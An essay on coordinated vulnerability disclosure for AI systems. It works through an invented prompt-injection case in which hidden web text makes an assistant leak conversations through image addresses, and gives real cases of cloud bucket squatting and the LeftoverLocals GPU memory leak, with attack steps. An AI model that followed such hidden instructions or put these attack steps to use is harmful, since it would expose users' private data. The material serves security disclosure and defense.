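# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI systems: why both sides must disclose and be receptive

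## How coordinated disclosure works, and what changes when the product is an AI system

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's security. Security researchers and software companies developed the practice over about three decades for operating systems, browsers and other ordinary programs. They now also use it for AI systems, where the same flaw often appears in several companies' products.

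Suppose Alder, an invented company, runs a chat assistant that can read web pages. An engineer there discovers that hidden text on a page can tell the assistant to copy the user's conversation into the address of an image. When the user's browser loads the image, the conversation goes to whoever controls that address. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, meaning text hidden in material a model reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Alder spends an afternoon changing its assistant so that it no longer loads images from unknown addresses. This protects its own users, but Alder tells nobody about the flaw. A competitor, Birch, built its assistant in much the same way, so Birch's users stay exposed until Birch finds and fixes the flaw itself, and an attacker may find it first.

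### From discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and companies since 1988, and much of the field follows its advice. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to two questions that anyone who knows of a flaw should keep asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know and when? The process ends when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to know.

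The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, usually the same person, passes the information on. The vendor makes or runs the product and can change it. The deployer, such as a hospital's IT department, has to install the fix. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, helps when the others cannot manage alone. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that runs a hosted service is both vendor and deployer because it installs its own fixes.

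Suppose now that an outside researcher finds the image leak before Alder's engineer does. In the order that CERT/CC gives in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the case would run roughly like this:

1. The researcher discovers that a web page can make the assistant leak a conversation, and writes down how to trigger it.
2. She sends the write-up privately to Alder's security address and tells nobody else.
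3. Alder acknowledges the report, so that she knows a person has read it.
4. An engineer at Alder reproduces the leak, judges how serious it is and ranks it against the other work waiting.
5. Alder plans and tests a fix and tells her when to expect it. She may check that it works.
6. Alder releases the fix. On its own servers that can take minutes. With software that customers install, release is only the start, because each customer has to act.
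7. On an agreed date, Alder and the researcher publish advisories, short notices that describe the flaw and tell users what to do. The notices usually carry a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability.

CERT/CC admits that its own version of this list is somewhat idealised. Some reports are too vague for anyone to reproduce. Some vendors stop answering, more often because their attention has shifted than because they intend to. In CERT/CC's experience, companies new to the process go through something like the stages of grief, beginning with denial. A researcher who gets no reply may warn the vendor that she will publish and then do so, or ask a coordinator to try to reach the vendor.

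The researcher tells Alder about a flaw it didn't know of and keeps the flaw private for a while. In return, she gets a fix and whatever else the vendor offers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe the usual inducements as recognition, some protection from legal action and, where the vendor runs a bug bounty, payment for accepted reports. Alder commits staff time and accepts that the flaw will become public, but it gets to prepare before attackers read about it. This exchange works only if the vendor is receptive, meaning that it has a working channel for reports, investigates what arrives, answers, and then either acts or explains why it will not.

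Some finders reject this arrangement and publish everything immediately, often with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. CERT/CC gives their reasons in *Disclosure Choices*: users learn the full extent of the problem and can defend themselves or buy something else, customers can press the vendor to act, and other researchers can confirm the finding. But attackers get the same information at the same time, and many users can do little to protect themselves if no fix exists.

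Some people also favor keeping flaws secret, vendors because they want to avoid bad press and some finders because they hope nobody else will notice the flaw. CERT/CC points out that there is little evidence on how often flaws go unnoticed by others, because such flaws stay hidden. Two people do sometimes find the same flaw independently. In *Multiparty CVD*, CERT/CC calls documented cases relatively rare and says the best-known is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library that had two CVE identifiers for a time.

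### When several vendors have the same flaw

CERT/CC no longer regards disclosure to a single vendor as the normal case. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), its proposal for a formal disclosure protocol, uses "CVD" and "multi-party CVD" interchangeably and treats disclosure to one vendor as a special case. So many products share components that a vulnerability often affects more than one vendor.

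Products can share a flaw in two ways. In what CERT/CC calls a vertical supply chain, the flaw is in one component, such as a library, that many products include. One vendor writes the fix and the others build it into their products, and each extra step makes it less likely that the fix reaches users in good time. In a horizontal supply chain, every vendor has made the same mistake in its own code, perhaps by following a faulty specification or copying a tutorial example, and must write its own fix. CERT/CC encountered this with Android apps that left encrypted connections open to interception. It identified more than 23,000 such apps and dealt with thousands of vendors, and its spot checks showed that many developers had separately made the same errors.

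The flaw that Alder and Birch share is horizontal. The example now adds a third company, Cedar, which ships its assistant inside software that customers install on their own machines. The dates below are invented, but the 45-day period comes from CERT/CC's outline of its own process. Other finders commonly allow 90 days, and some now allow fewer.

| Date | What happens | Who knows by the end of the day |
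|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The researcher finds the leak in Alder's assistant and reports it to Alder. | Researcher, Alder |
| 3 March | Alder reproduces the leak, recognises a design that rival assistants share, and tells the researcher so. | Researcher, Alder |
| 4 March | The two take the case to a coordinator, which checks the report and writes to Birch and Cedar. It plans to publish on 18 April, 45 days later. | Coordinator as well |
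| 6 March | Birch confirms that its assistant leaks too and accepts the embargo, the period in which everyone keeps the flaw private. Cedar does not answer. | Birch as well |
| 10 March | Alder has a fix ready and wants to announce it. The coordinator asks it to wait. | No change |
| 20 March | The coordinator reaches an engineer at Cedar through a contact at Birch. Cedar confirms the flaw and asks for more time. | Cedar as well |
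| 24 March | All parties agree to publish on 2 May. | No change |
| 2 May | The vendors, the researcher and the coordinator publish together. | Everyone |
| After 2 May | Cedar's customers install the update, some of them late. | Everyone |

CERT/CC recommends using a coordinator when a case involves so many vendors, partly because it reduces the number of conversations needed. Among N participants there are N(N−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so the five parties in the table make ten pairs. If everyone talks only to the coordinator, four conversations are enough. With twenty vendors, a researcher and a coordinator, there are 231 pairs, but only 21 conversations are needed if they all go through the coordinator. However, the coordinator can become a bottleneck.

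The hardest day in the table is 10 March, when Alder must choose between making its customers wait for Cedar and exposing Cedar's customers to attack by releasing its fix first. CERT/CC says there is no single right answer. The choice is easier for Alder because it hosts its product. It can change its own servers on 10 March and delay only the announcement, though somebody may notice the change and work out the reason. Cedar can't do this because it has to send its customers an update, and anyone with a copy can compare the old version with the new.

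CERT/CC argues that vendors should wait for one another before releasing fixes because they will have to coordinate again. In a single case, each vendor does best by releasing as soon as its fix is ready. Over many cases, the others will probably leave out a vendor that keeps releasing early, and a vendor that is fastest now may later be the slowest and want the others to wait. Coordinators sometimes withhold a report from a vendor they do not trust to cooperate, but they have to weigh this against the harm to the vendor's customers, who will not have a fix in time for publication.

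### A vendor that has fixed a shared flaw becomes a finder

Alder received the report as a vendor, but on 3 March it also became a finder, because its engineer recognised a design that rivals shared and Alder now knew something that Birch and Cedar needed to know and didn't. Alder still has to consider who else needs to know, even though its own product is safe. Householder counts disclosure "from Vendors and Coordinators to other Vendors and Coordinators" among the ordinary events of a case.

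A vendor therefore has to be able to both receive and send reports. If Alder had ignored the researcher, all three products would have stayed vulnerable unless she took her report elsewhere. If Alder had fixed its own assistant and kept quiet, Birch's users would have been no safer than before. And if Birch had offered no address to write to, or someone there had deleted the message as spam, Alder's willingness to share what it knew would not have protected Birch's users.

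Alder still has reasons to keep quiet. Telling Birch takes staff time, may reveal how Alder's product works and spares a competitor embarrassment. Alder may not be sure that Birch has the flaw, and probing a rival's product without permission carries legal risk. Alder also has a reason to tell Birch, since it will want to hear from Birch in future cases. But CERT/CC makes that argument about vendors who release too early, which everyone can see. Silence is harder to punish because Birch may never learn that Alder knew about the flaw.

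Some AI companies have published policies for their work as finders. In June 2025 OpenAI announced its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it discovers in other organisations' software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the announcement, explains that OpenAI expected such disclosure to become a necessary practice as AI systems grow more capable. The policy sets no strict deadline. OpenAI may publish if the vendor agrees, if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or if the vendor is unreachable or unlikely to act.

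### What is different about AI systems

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and disclosure works for that part as it always has. The model creates new problems, and the first is reproducing the flaw. A conventional bug usually behaves the same way every time. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may follow the hidden text on one try and ignore it on the next. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) therefore argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a reported problem in a machine-learning model must meet a threshold of statistical validity.

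If the image attack works 3 times in 100 and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is 0.97 to the power n. An engineer who tries 20 times has a 54 per cent chance of never seeing the leak, and may close the report in good faith. She needs 99 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The same calculation applies when she tests the fix, because a hundred clean runs are still compatible with an attack that works about 3 per cent of the time. A useful report therefore includes the number of tries, the attack's success rate and the version of the model tested.

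Flaws in AI systems are also harder to repair. In a conventional program, an engineer finds the faulty lines and changes them. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and no line corresponds to the flaw. Retraining the model is slow and may not remove the problem. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade and have made little progress against them. Vendors often have to settle for a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Alder's change was partly of this kind. It closed the route out through images, but the model still follows hidden instructions, and attackers will look for other routes.

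An embargo exists to give vendors time for a fix, which is a problem when a flaw can't be patched. Sinha and colleagues suggest that unpatchable flaws, especially in openly released models, may need longer timelines and coordination among more parties. CERT/CC warns that every added party and week makes a leak more likely, so a long embargo makes sense only if vendors can have some mitigation ready by the time it ends. Sinha and colleagues also propose treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Alder could then close the image-leak case while the class, prompt injection, stays open.

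How the vendor distributes a model affects how its flaws can be fixed. A vendor can update a hosted model for every user at once, which makes it quicker to repair than most software, but a finder's demonstration of a flaw can also stop working overnight with no explanation. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies already out or the variants others have trained from them. A business that runs such a model for its own customers can still add filters or limit what the model has access to, but it has to hear about the flaw first, and the developer may have no list of who runs its model. Sinha and colleagues' claim that vulnerabilities in open-weight models cannot be mitigated after release is therefore too strong for these businesses, though it is right about a person who downloads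 a model to misuse it, since that person controls any filter around it.

Flaws also transfer between models. CERT/CC calls horizontal cases rare in ordinary software, but they appear to be common among AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, says that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that several parties may have a role in mitigating a single failure.

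Sometimes there is no obvious vendor to tell. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The people who devised the method do not run the affected products. The developers who use it were the right people to notify, but CERT/CC had no way to list them or to tell which products contained such a model.

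Finally, it is hard to say what counts as a vulnerability. Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability must allow someone to violate a stated or implied security policy. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to one group of patients than to another violates no such policy and involves no attacker. Cattell and colleagues note that many widely reported cases of bias fall outside the accepted definition, and they propose a disclosure process for flaws in general, a broader class that includes harmful or unintended behaviour with no attacker. Cataloguing these flaws is similarly difficult. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked as a thought experiment what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Five years later some do, but *FLARE-AI* finds that the existing system lacks precedent for many cases specific to machine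 learning.

### Two early assessments

In *Securing AI*, a report from about 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described four differences between machine-learning vulnerabilities and ordinary ones. Two have held up. Patches often fix only part of a vulnerability while adding expense or reducing performance, and many systems remain vulnerable because their vendors cannot or will not patch them. CSET concluded that disclosures should stress mitigations and inform users and their security teams as well as vendors. This advice suits open-weight models very well but hosted ones less, because users of a hosted assistant can be careful with it or stop using it, but only the vendor can change it.

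CSET's other two points look dated. It expected a flaw to be specific to one user's system, because systems adapt to the people who use them. That still happens when a company trains its own variant of a model, but very many people now use the same few hosted models, and a flaw in one of those affects all its users. CSET also judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle, and more useful as warnings than as threats. It was considering obstacles such as changing light, noisy transmission and redundant sensors, which matter for an attack on a camera, but a prompt injection is text and can reach the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. But CSET's advice to include working exploits in reports has become more useful, because a flaw that appears 3 times in 100 is hard to reproduce.

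In 2024, CERT/CC's staff reviewed their own cases in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Piao and colleagues cite that paper for the point that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, the lists of attacks that security teams plan for. This makes the flaws harder to classify, report and repair. The point still held two years later, when *FLARE-AI* described the arrangements for reporting AI flaws as fragmented.

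### The case against special treatment

Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view that AI flaws don't need rules of their own, because a flaw should be judged by its outcome. In an SQL injection, a familiar attack, someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. If an attacker's command leaks private data, users are equally harmed whether it went through a database or a language model, so on this view the vendor should treat both as vulnerabilities.

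Sinha and colleagues reach a similar position by considering how attackers behave. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the code around it. Ordinary computing also has flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry copes by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. A secure system can contain insecure parts if the controls around them are good enough. Sinha and colleagues therefore reject separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI. Supporters of separate institutions reply that adopting cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

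The image leak supports Sinha and colleagues' case for judging by outcome. Private data escaped, any security team would recognise the harm, and a change to ordinary code stopped it. But judging by outcome settles only whether a report deserves action, not how many times Alder's engineer should try the attack before giving up, or how long three vendors should keep quiet about a weakness none of them can remove. It is also little help with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. An attacker who gets instructions for making a weapon hasn't read anyone's data or broken into anyone's account, and the same input may work on a competitor's model.

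## Google's Vertex AI flaws and the second cloud provider

In 2023 Google was in roughly the position of Alder, the invented company that fixes a flaw its competitors may share. Before launching its Gemini models that year, Google had its Cloud Vulnerability Research team look for weaknesses in Vertex AI, a platform on which its cloud customers train, adapt and run machine-learning models. The team found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Google fixed them and changed parts of the platform's design to make it harder to attack. Unlike Alder's engineer, the team then examined another large cloud provider, found similar vulnerabilities there and reported them through that provider's standard disclosure process, as any outside researcher would.

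Phil Venables (2024) gave this account in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter he wrote as Google Cloud's chief information security officer. He says the second provider's flaws were in its tuning architecture. Tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this works on Vertex AI. A tuning job can run the customer's code on machines Google manages, under an account with access to the customer's stored data. Any provider that offers tuning has to connect the code, the machines and the data, so two companies can make the same mistake without copying each other's code.

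Venables leaves the mechanism and the individual fixes to the team's post on Google's Bug Hunters blog. He does not name the second provider or say when Google wrote to it or whether it fixed anything. It is also unclear how many providers the team told, because in the passage he quotes, the team refers to "similar cloud providers" in one sentence and describes only one in the next. His account is good evidence that a vendor will sometimes act as a finder for a competitor, but it doesn't show whether the competitor was receptive.

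### Venables's argument against silence

Venables argues that when a vendor fixes a vulnerability without disclosing it, similar or identical ones are more likely to survive on other platforms. He wants AI companies to treat publishing vulnerability research as normal, and he thinks that stigmatising the discovery of flaws helps only attackers.

For this to work, vendors must tend to have the same flaws, and a vendor that hears of a flaw in another's product must check its own. The second provider's case supports the first condition. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, Sara Ann Brackett's 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also supports it, citing research showing that cloud services built independently can have similar flaws because they share open-source components or common designs. Venables offers no evidence for the second condition, that vendors check their own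 products.

He also treats private reports and publication as one activity, though a private report reaches only the vendors the finder thought to examine. Google did both, reporting privately to the second provider before publishing. Any third provider with the same weakness would have learned of it from Google's blog, at the same time as attackers. Brackett warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack mature security operations, and these companies seem the most likely to learn of flaws late.

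Google had its own reasons to publish. Venables says that disclosing flaws builds trust in a new technology, and a newsletter for security executives is also a good place to advertise how hard Google tests its platform. Publishing carried little risk, since Google had already fixed the flaws and did not name any competitor.

Other firms may have more to lose from disclosure. A vendor that admits a serious flaw invites bad press and awkward questions from customers, while a competitor that says nothing looks safer. The vendor's lawyers may also worry that customers will use the admission against it. A 2015 US law gives companies liability and antitrust protection when they share threat information with one another or the government, but Brackett reports that it lapsed in September 2025 and that Congress then extended it only to September 2026. Publishing technical details can also help attackers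 exploit any platform that still has the flaw, though an embargo largely addresses that risk. The risk to reputation is harder to address, because cloud providers have little obligation to disclose flaws at all.

Brackett finds that providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. Google and Microsoft announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE identifiers for critical vulnerabilities, but they decide which ones are critical. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the Vertex AI platform include two entries from October 2023, both about open-source components, and no others until February 2026. The bulletins do not include the flaws Venables wrote about.

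### Outside finders on the same platform

Unit 42 published *ModeLeak* a month after Venables's article. It described two flaws, the first in the part of Vertex AI that handles tuning. Someone with permission to create a custom tuning job could make the job run their own code and then act as the account it ran under. That account could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and read all the tables in its data warehouse.

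In the second attack, Unit 42 supposed that an attacker had put a poisoned model in a public repository and that a customer's data scientist had found and deployed it. In the test, the running model gave Unit 42 control of an account called "custom-online-prediction". The account had only read access, but that was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project. The copies included adapters, the extra weights that tuning adds to a language model, even though Google's console did not let customers export tuned models.

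Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 gives no dates for its report or the fixes, but one of its screenshots shows a model evaluation from 8 December 2023, the week Google launched Gemini, so some of the testing took place after Google's team had started its review. The team may have missed these flaws, or found them but not yet fixed them.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported another case of excessive permissions. The default account for Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents, could read all of a customer's stored data. Google changed the deployment process and its documentation, and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that had narrower permissions. This mitigation protects only the customers who follow the advice.

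### One naming flaw at two companies

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, concerns the software kit for using Vertex AI from Python. Google Cloud stores customers' files in buckets, and no two buckets can have the same name. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the kit built a name from the customer's project ID and region, such as "my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1". It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

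Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first. Researchers call this bucket squatting. In Unit 42's test the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker creates the bucket in their own project and opens it to every Google Cloud user.
2. The victim uploads a model. The kit finds that the bucket exists and sends the file there.
3. After 0.8 seconds, a small program that the attacker has left waiting detects the file. By 1.4 seconds it has replaced the file with a malicious one.
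4. At about 2.5 seconds, Google's service reads the replacement.
5. The victim deploys the model, and loading it runs the attacker's code, because the file is in Python's pickle format, which can carry code as well as data.

The attacker needed no access to the victim's project. The attack worked only if the victim left the bucket setting blank and their default bucket did not yet exist in that region, as is normal for a project new to Vertex AI there.

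Unit 42 then used the malicious model to steal the credentials of the "custom-online-prediction" account, which it had also used in 2024. The credentials again let Unit 42 read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one complete model with its trained weights. Google had fixed the specific problems in the earlier report, but the account still had access to far more than a single deployment needed.

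Google handled the new report quickly. Unit 42 sent it on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it top priority four days later. On 31 March Google added random characters to the bucket name. On 15 April, 41 days after the report, it completed the fix by adding a check on the bucket's owner. Unit 42 told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no attackers using the flaw.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google's larger competitor, had dealt with the same mistake two years earlier. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes six AWS services that created buckets with predictable names. One was SageMaker, which, like Vertex AI, is a platform for building and running machine-learning models. SageMaker formed the bucket's name from the word "sagemaker", the region and the customer's account number. An attacker who took the name first could read or alter the data that customers imported to train their models.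 The attacker could also claim the name in advance in every region the victim had not yet used.

AWS usually fixed the problem by adding a random or sequential number to a bucket name that was already taken, or by asking the user for a different name. Aqua, a cloud security company, advised other developers to put random characters in bucket names and to verify who owns a bucket before using it. Google's two fixes in 2026 used the same measures.

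| Date | Cloud | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | AWS | Aqua Security reports the flaw in SageMaker and four other services, and in a sixth two days later. |
| 25 March 2024 | AWS | AWS confirms that it has fixed SageMaker. |
| August 2024 | AWS | Aqua Security presents the research at two large security conferences. |
| 20 February 2026 | Google | Google publishes a bucket-squatting flaw in Vertex AI Experiments. |
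| 5 March 2026 | Google | Unit 42 reports the flaw in model uploads. |
| 15 April 2026 | Google | Google completes the fix for uploads. |

GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, credits Omer Amiad, another outside finder, with reporting the flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for comparing training runs. In *Kicking the Bucket*, Amiad traces three serious flaws in Google's Gemini Enterprise, Cloud Run and Vertex AI to bucket squatting. Google published its bulletin on Experiments 13 days before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw. Judging by the version numbers, Unit 42 was testing releases newer than the one that fixed Experiments. Google had corrected the bucket naming in one function but not in another.

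AWS's Athena service also once used predictable bucket names, and AWS had already changed that when Aqua found the flaw in the other six services. Knowledge of a flaw can evidently fail to spread between teams in one company, so it is not surprising that it fails to spread between competitors.

### What publication alone achieved

Unit 42 reported the flaw in model uploads to Google 19 months after Aqua's talks. Google had not removed it in that time, although anyone there could have read a detailed description of it, with remedies. Venables argued for openness two months after the talks, while Google's software development kit had a kind of flaw that AWS had already fixed. Aqua's timeline lists reports only to AWS, and its advice is mainly for AWS users. An AWS spokesperson told SC Media that the company had fixed the problem and that customers did not need to do anything. Neither Aqua's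 account nor the AWS statement gave Google a specific reason to check Vertex AI.

Direct reports led to much faster fixes. AWS fixed SageMaker 38 days after hearing from Aqua, and Google took 41 days after hearing from Unit 42. A private message to Google in 2024 might therefore have saved well over a year. But the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of direct reporting, because Aqua and Unit 42 had each found the flaw in a particular product and shown how to exploit it. A general warning that other clouds might have the problem would have left Google to do that work itself.

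Publication may still have helped by giving later finders a pattern to look for. Unit 42 used a language model to search the kit's code for places where predictable inputs determined which cloud resources the kit used, and says that such analysis once took days and is now much faster. Google could have searched its own code the same way, but an attacker could too, which makes it riskier for a vendor to ignore flaws that others have published. To benefit from competitors' disclosures, a vendor has to read them as possible reports about its own products.

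This is harder when the public record is incomplete. The Experiments flaw has a CVE identifier, although Google told customers they needed to take no action. The upload flaw required customers to install a new version, and Google had given it the highest severity, yet The Hacker News found no CVE identifier for it in June 2026. Brackett also finds that no mechanism exists for identifying flaws shared across cloud platforms, so each provider has to spot them on its own.

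AWS has since gone further than fixing one service at a time. In March 2026, it began letting customers reserve bucket names for their own account so that nobody else can take them (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). Heise online's *AWS S3*, a German news report, overstates the change when it says this ends bucket squatting for new buckets, because the feature is optional and doesn't protect programs that still create buckets the old way. It also doesn't protect Google's customers. Those who let the Vertex AI kit choose a bucket are protected by the ownership check only if they have installed a version that includes it.

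## LeftoverLocals: one memory leak in several makers' graphics chips

Aqua Security reported bucket squatting only to AWS. When Trail of Bits, another security company, found a memory leak in graphics chips in September 2023, it privately warned all the major makers of such chips through CERT/CC and gave them the same deadline. Their fixes still came at very different times. Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer, released a fix the month before publication. AMD took until June 2025 to release a protected Windows driver for the card that Trail of Bits had attacked.

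### How the memory leaks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed it for drawing images, and it now does most of the computing for machine learning. It contains many compute units, each with a small, fast scratch space called local memory. A program copies the numbers it needs most often into local memory. When the program finishes, the GPU starts the next one, which may belong to another user. The affected chips did not clear local memory between programs, so a program that read this memory before writing to it got whatever the previous program had left there.

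Tyler Sorensen, who worked for Trail of Bits and taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found the leak. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes his two-program test. A "writer" fills local memory with a known value, such as 123. A "listener", which a different user or app can run, reads local memory without first writing to it and looks for that value. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.

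Larger chips leak more. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB, and the listener could copy that much in a single run. When Trail of Bits ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on the card, each of the model's roughly 33 layers leaked about 5.5 MB, so one query leaked about 181 MB.

### From leaked numbers to a readable answer

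Most of the leaked data is fragments of large tables of numbers. To get text from it, the attacker first collects about 80 MB of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Trail of Bits judged this enough to recognise an open-weight model, which the attacker then downloads in full.

The listener then waits for the model's last layer, which multiplies its weights by a short list of numbers to work out the next piece of text. The weights take up about 128 MB, far more than the listener can catch, but the attacker already has them from the download. The list takes up only 4 KB and fits in local memory, so the listener gets all of it. The attacker repeats the multiplication and reads the victim's answer as the model produces it. The stolen text had some repeated, missing or wrong words, but not enough to hide what the model had written.

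This demonstration was somewhat easier than a real attack. Trail of Bits replaced part of llama.cpp, the open-source program that ran the model, with its own code that kept the whole list in local memory. It said a more complex method would work without this change but did not demonstrate one. It also assumed that recognising the model would be straightforward.

The attacker had to run a program, called a listener, on the victim's machine while the victim was using the GPU. The listener usually needed no special privileges and could be under ten lines long. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, even between Docker containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. Web pages could not exploit it because browsers add memory checks. On phones, the listener could not run in the background, so the attacker's app had to be on screen beside the victim's or swapped in quickly.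 Large cloud providers were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU, though Trail of Bits could not confirm this. The people most at risk were therefore those who shared a server or had installed a malicious program on their computer.

### The disclosure

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, a conference talk, date the discovery to the summer of 2023.

| Date | Event |
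|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | Trail of Bits reports the flaw to CERT/CC. |
| 11 September | CERT/CC acknowledges the report, starts contacting vendors and sets 11 December as the provisional date of publication. |
| 14–15 September | AMD and then Qualcomm acknowledge the report. |
| 22 September | The Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for GPUs, receives the report. |
| 29 September | NVIDIA replies that the flaw does not affect its chips. |
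| 22 November | Trail of Bits extends the embargo to 16 January because vendors have asked for more time. |
| December | Imagination releases a fix to its customers. |
| 11 January 2024 | Trail of Bits learns that Qualcomm has a patch for some devices and that Google will update ChromeOS. |
| 13 January | Apple replies and confirms fixes in two families of processors. |
| 14 January | Google tells Trail of Bits that the flaw affects some Imagination chips. |
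| 16 January | Trail of Bits and CERT/CC publish. |

The provisional date gave vendors about twice CERT/CC's usual 45 days, and the extension added another 36, for a total of 125 days by Trail of Bits' count. Trail of Bits heard about Qualcomm's patch and Google's update only in January, so publishing on the provisional date would probably have left more users exposed.

Contacting many vendors also helped. Trail of Bits had seen no leak on the Imagination chip it tested, but the disclosure included Imagination, which released a fix before Google reported the leak on other Imagination chips. If CERT/CC had written only to vendors with a confirmed leak, Imagination might have learned of the flaw on the same day as attackers. Khronos helped by putting the researchers in touch with people at several affected vendors.

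The embargo also gave companies further along the supply chain time to prepare. Keshri (2023) opened the entry *CVE-2023-4969 hw* in the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat on 4 December, six weeks before publication.

### How the vendors responded

| Vendor | First reply | Fixed by publication | Exposed at publication | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 13 January 2024 | A17 and M3 processors; apparently the third-generation iPad Air | MacBook Air with the M2 processor | CERT/CC's note, last revised on 17 January 2024, mentions no fix for the M2 |
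| AMD | 14 September 2023 | Nothing in AMD's own drivers | Its affected GPUs | Optional protection, product by product, from May 2024 |
| Qualcomm | 15 September 2023 | Some devices, with firmware version 2.07 | Possibly other devices | Further fixes depend on device makers |
| Imagination | Undated | Driver kit 23.3 | Products built with older kits | Fixed a related leak in January 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 29 September 2023 | Not affected | None known | Researchers found other kinds of leak |
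| Arm | Undated | Not affected | None known | No change |
| Intel | None to Trail of Bits | No leak on the device tested | None known | No change |

How soon a vendor replied was a poor guide to whether it had fixed the leak. AMD answered within three days of CERT/CC's first outreach but had no fix four months later. Apple ignored repeated messages from CERT/CC until three days before publication, yet it had already fixed some products. Trail of Bits discovered the iPad fix by retesting the device on 10 January. Either someone at Apple had acted on the report without replying, or Apple had found the leak itself. Its silence still did some harm, because outsiders had to test devices to learn which were safe. In a short statement published by CERT/CC, Apple thanked the researchers and named the A17 and M3, but it gave owners of older machines no advice.

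AMD's repair was harder than its slow delivery suggests. One open-source driver for its chips already wiped local memory, but it did so with a separate program that waited in the same queue as other users' programs, so a listener could run before the wipe. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running side by side on the GPU and clears the GPU's registers, another kind of fast storage, between processes. The Linux version also clears local memory, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the clearing finishes before any new task starts.

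AMD's protective mode slows down machines on which several programs share the GPU, so AMD leaves it off until an administrator turns it on. That is a reasonable default for a home computer with one user. On a shared server, an administrator who installs the new driver without reading the instructions leaves users unprotected. Trail of Bits observed that NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already seemed to clear local memory between programs, so the slowdown is evidently tolerable on some designs.

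AMD released its first fixes in May 2024, for data-centre products. Its Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the demonstration, came out on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after publication. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, it planned to release Windows drivers for several older series that October. Google released a fix for AMD's chips sooner than AMD did. On 18 January 2024, it shipped the fix to the affected ChromeOS devices on its long-term support channel (Nallari, 2024, *Long Term Support Channel Update for ChromeOS*). Google had told Trail of Bits that the update would cover both AMD and Qualcomm hardware.

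The vendors that called their products unaffected gave different reasons. Arm examined some non-zero data that the listener had read on Arm chips and explained that it came from the same process, so nothing had leaked. Microsoft told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as not affected, although Trail of Bits had seen the leak on Windows computers.

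Earlier academic work had shown that NVIDIA's chips leaked local memory between processes, and Trail of Bits suggests that this may be why it found no leak in them. The earlier researchers tested only NVIDIA's chips. Their results were public, but chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm still had the same kind of leak in 2023.

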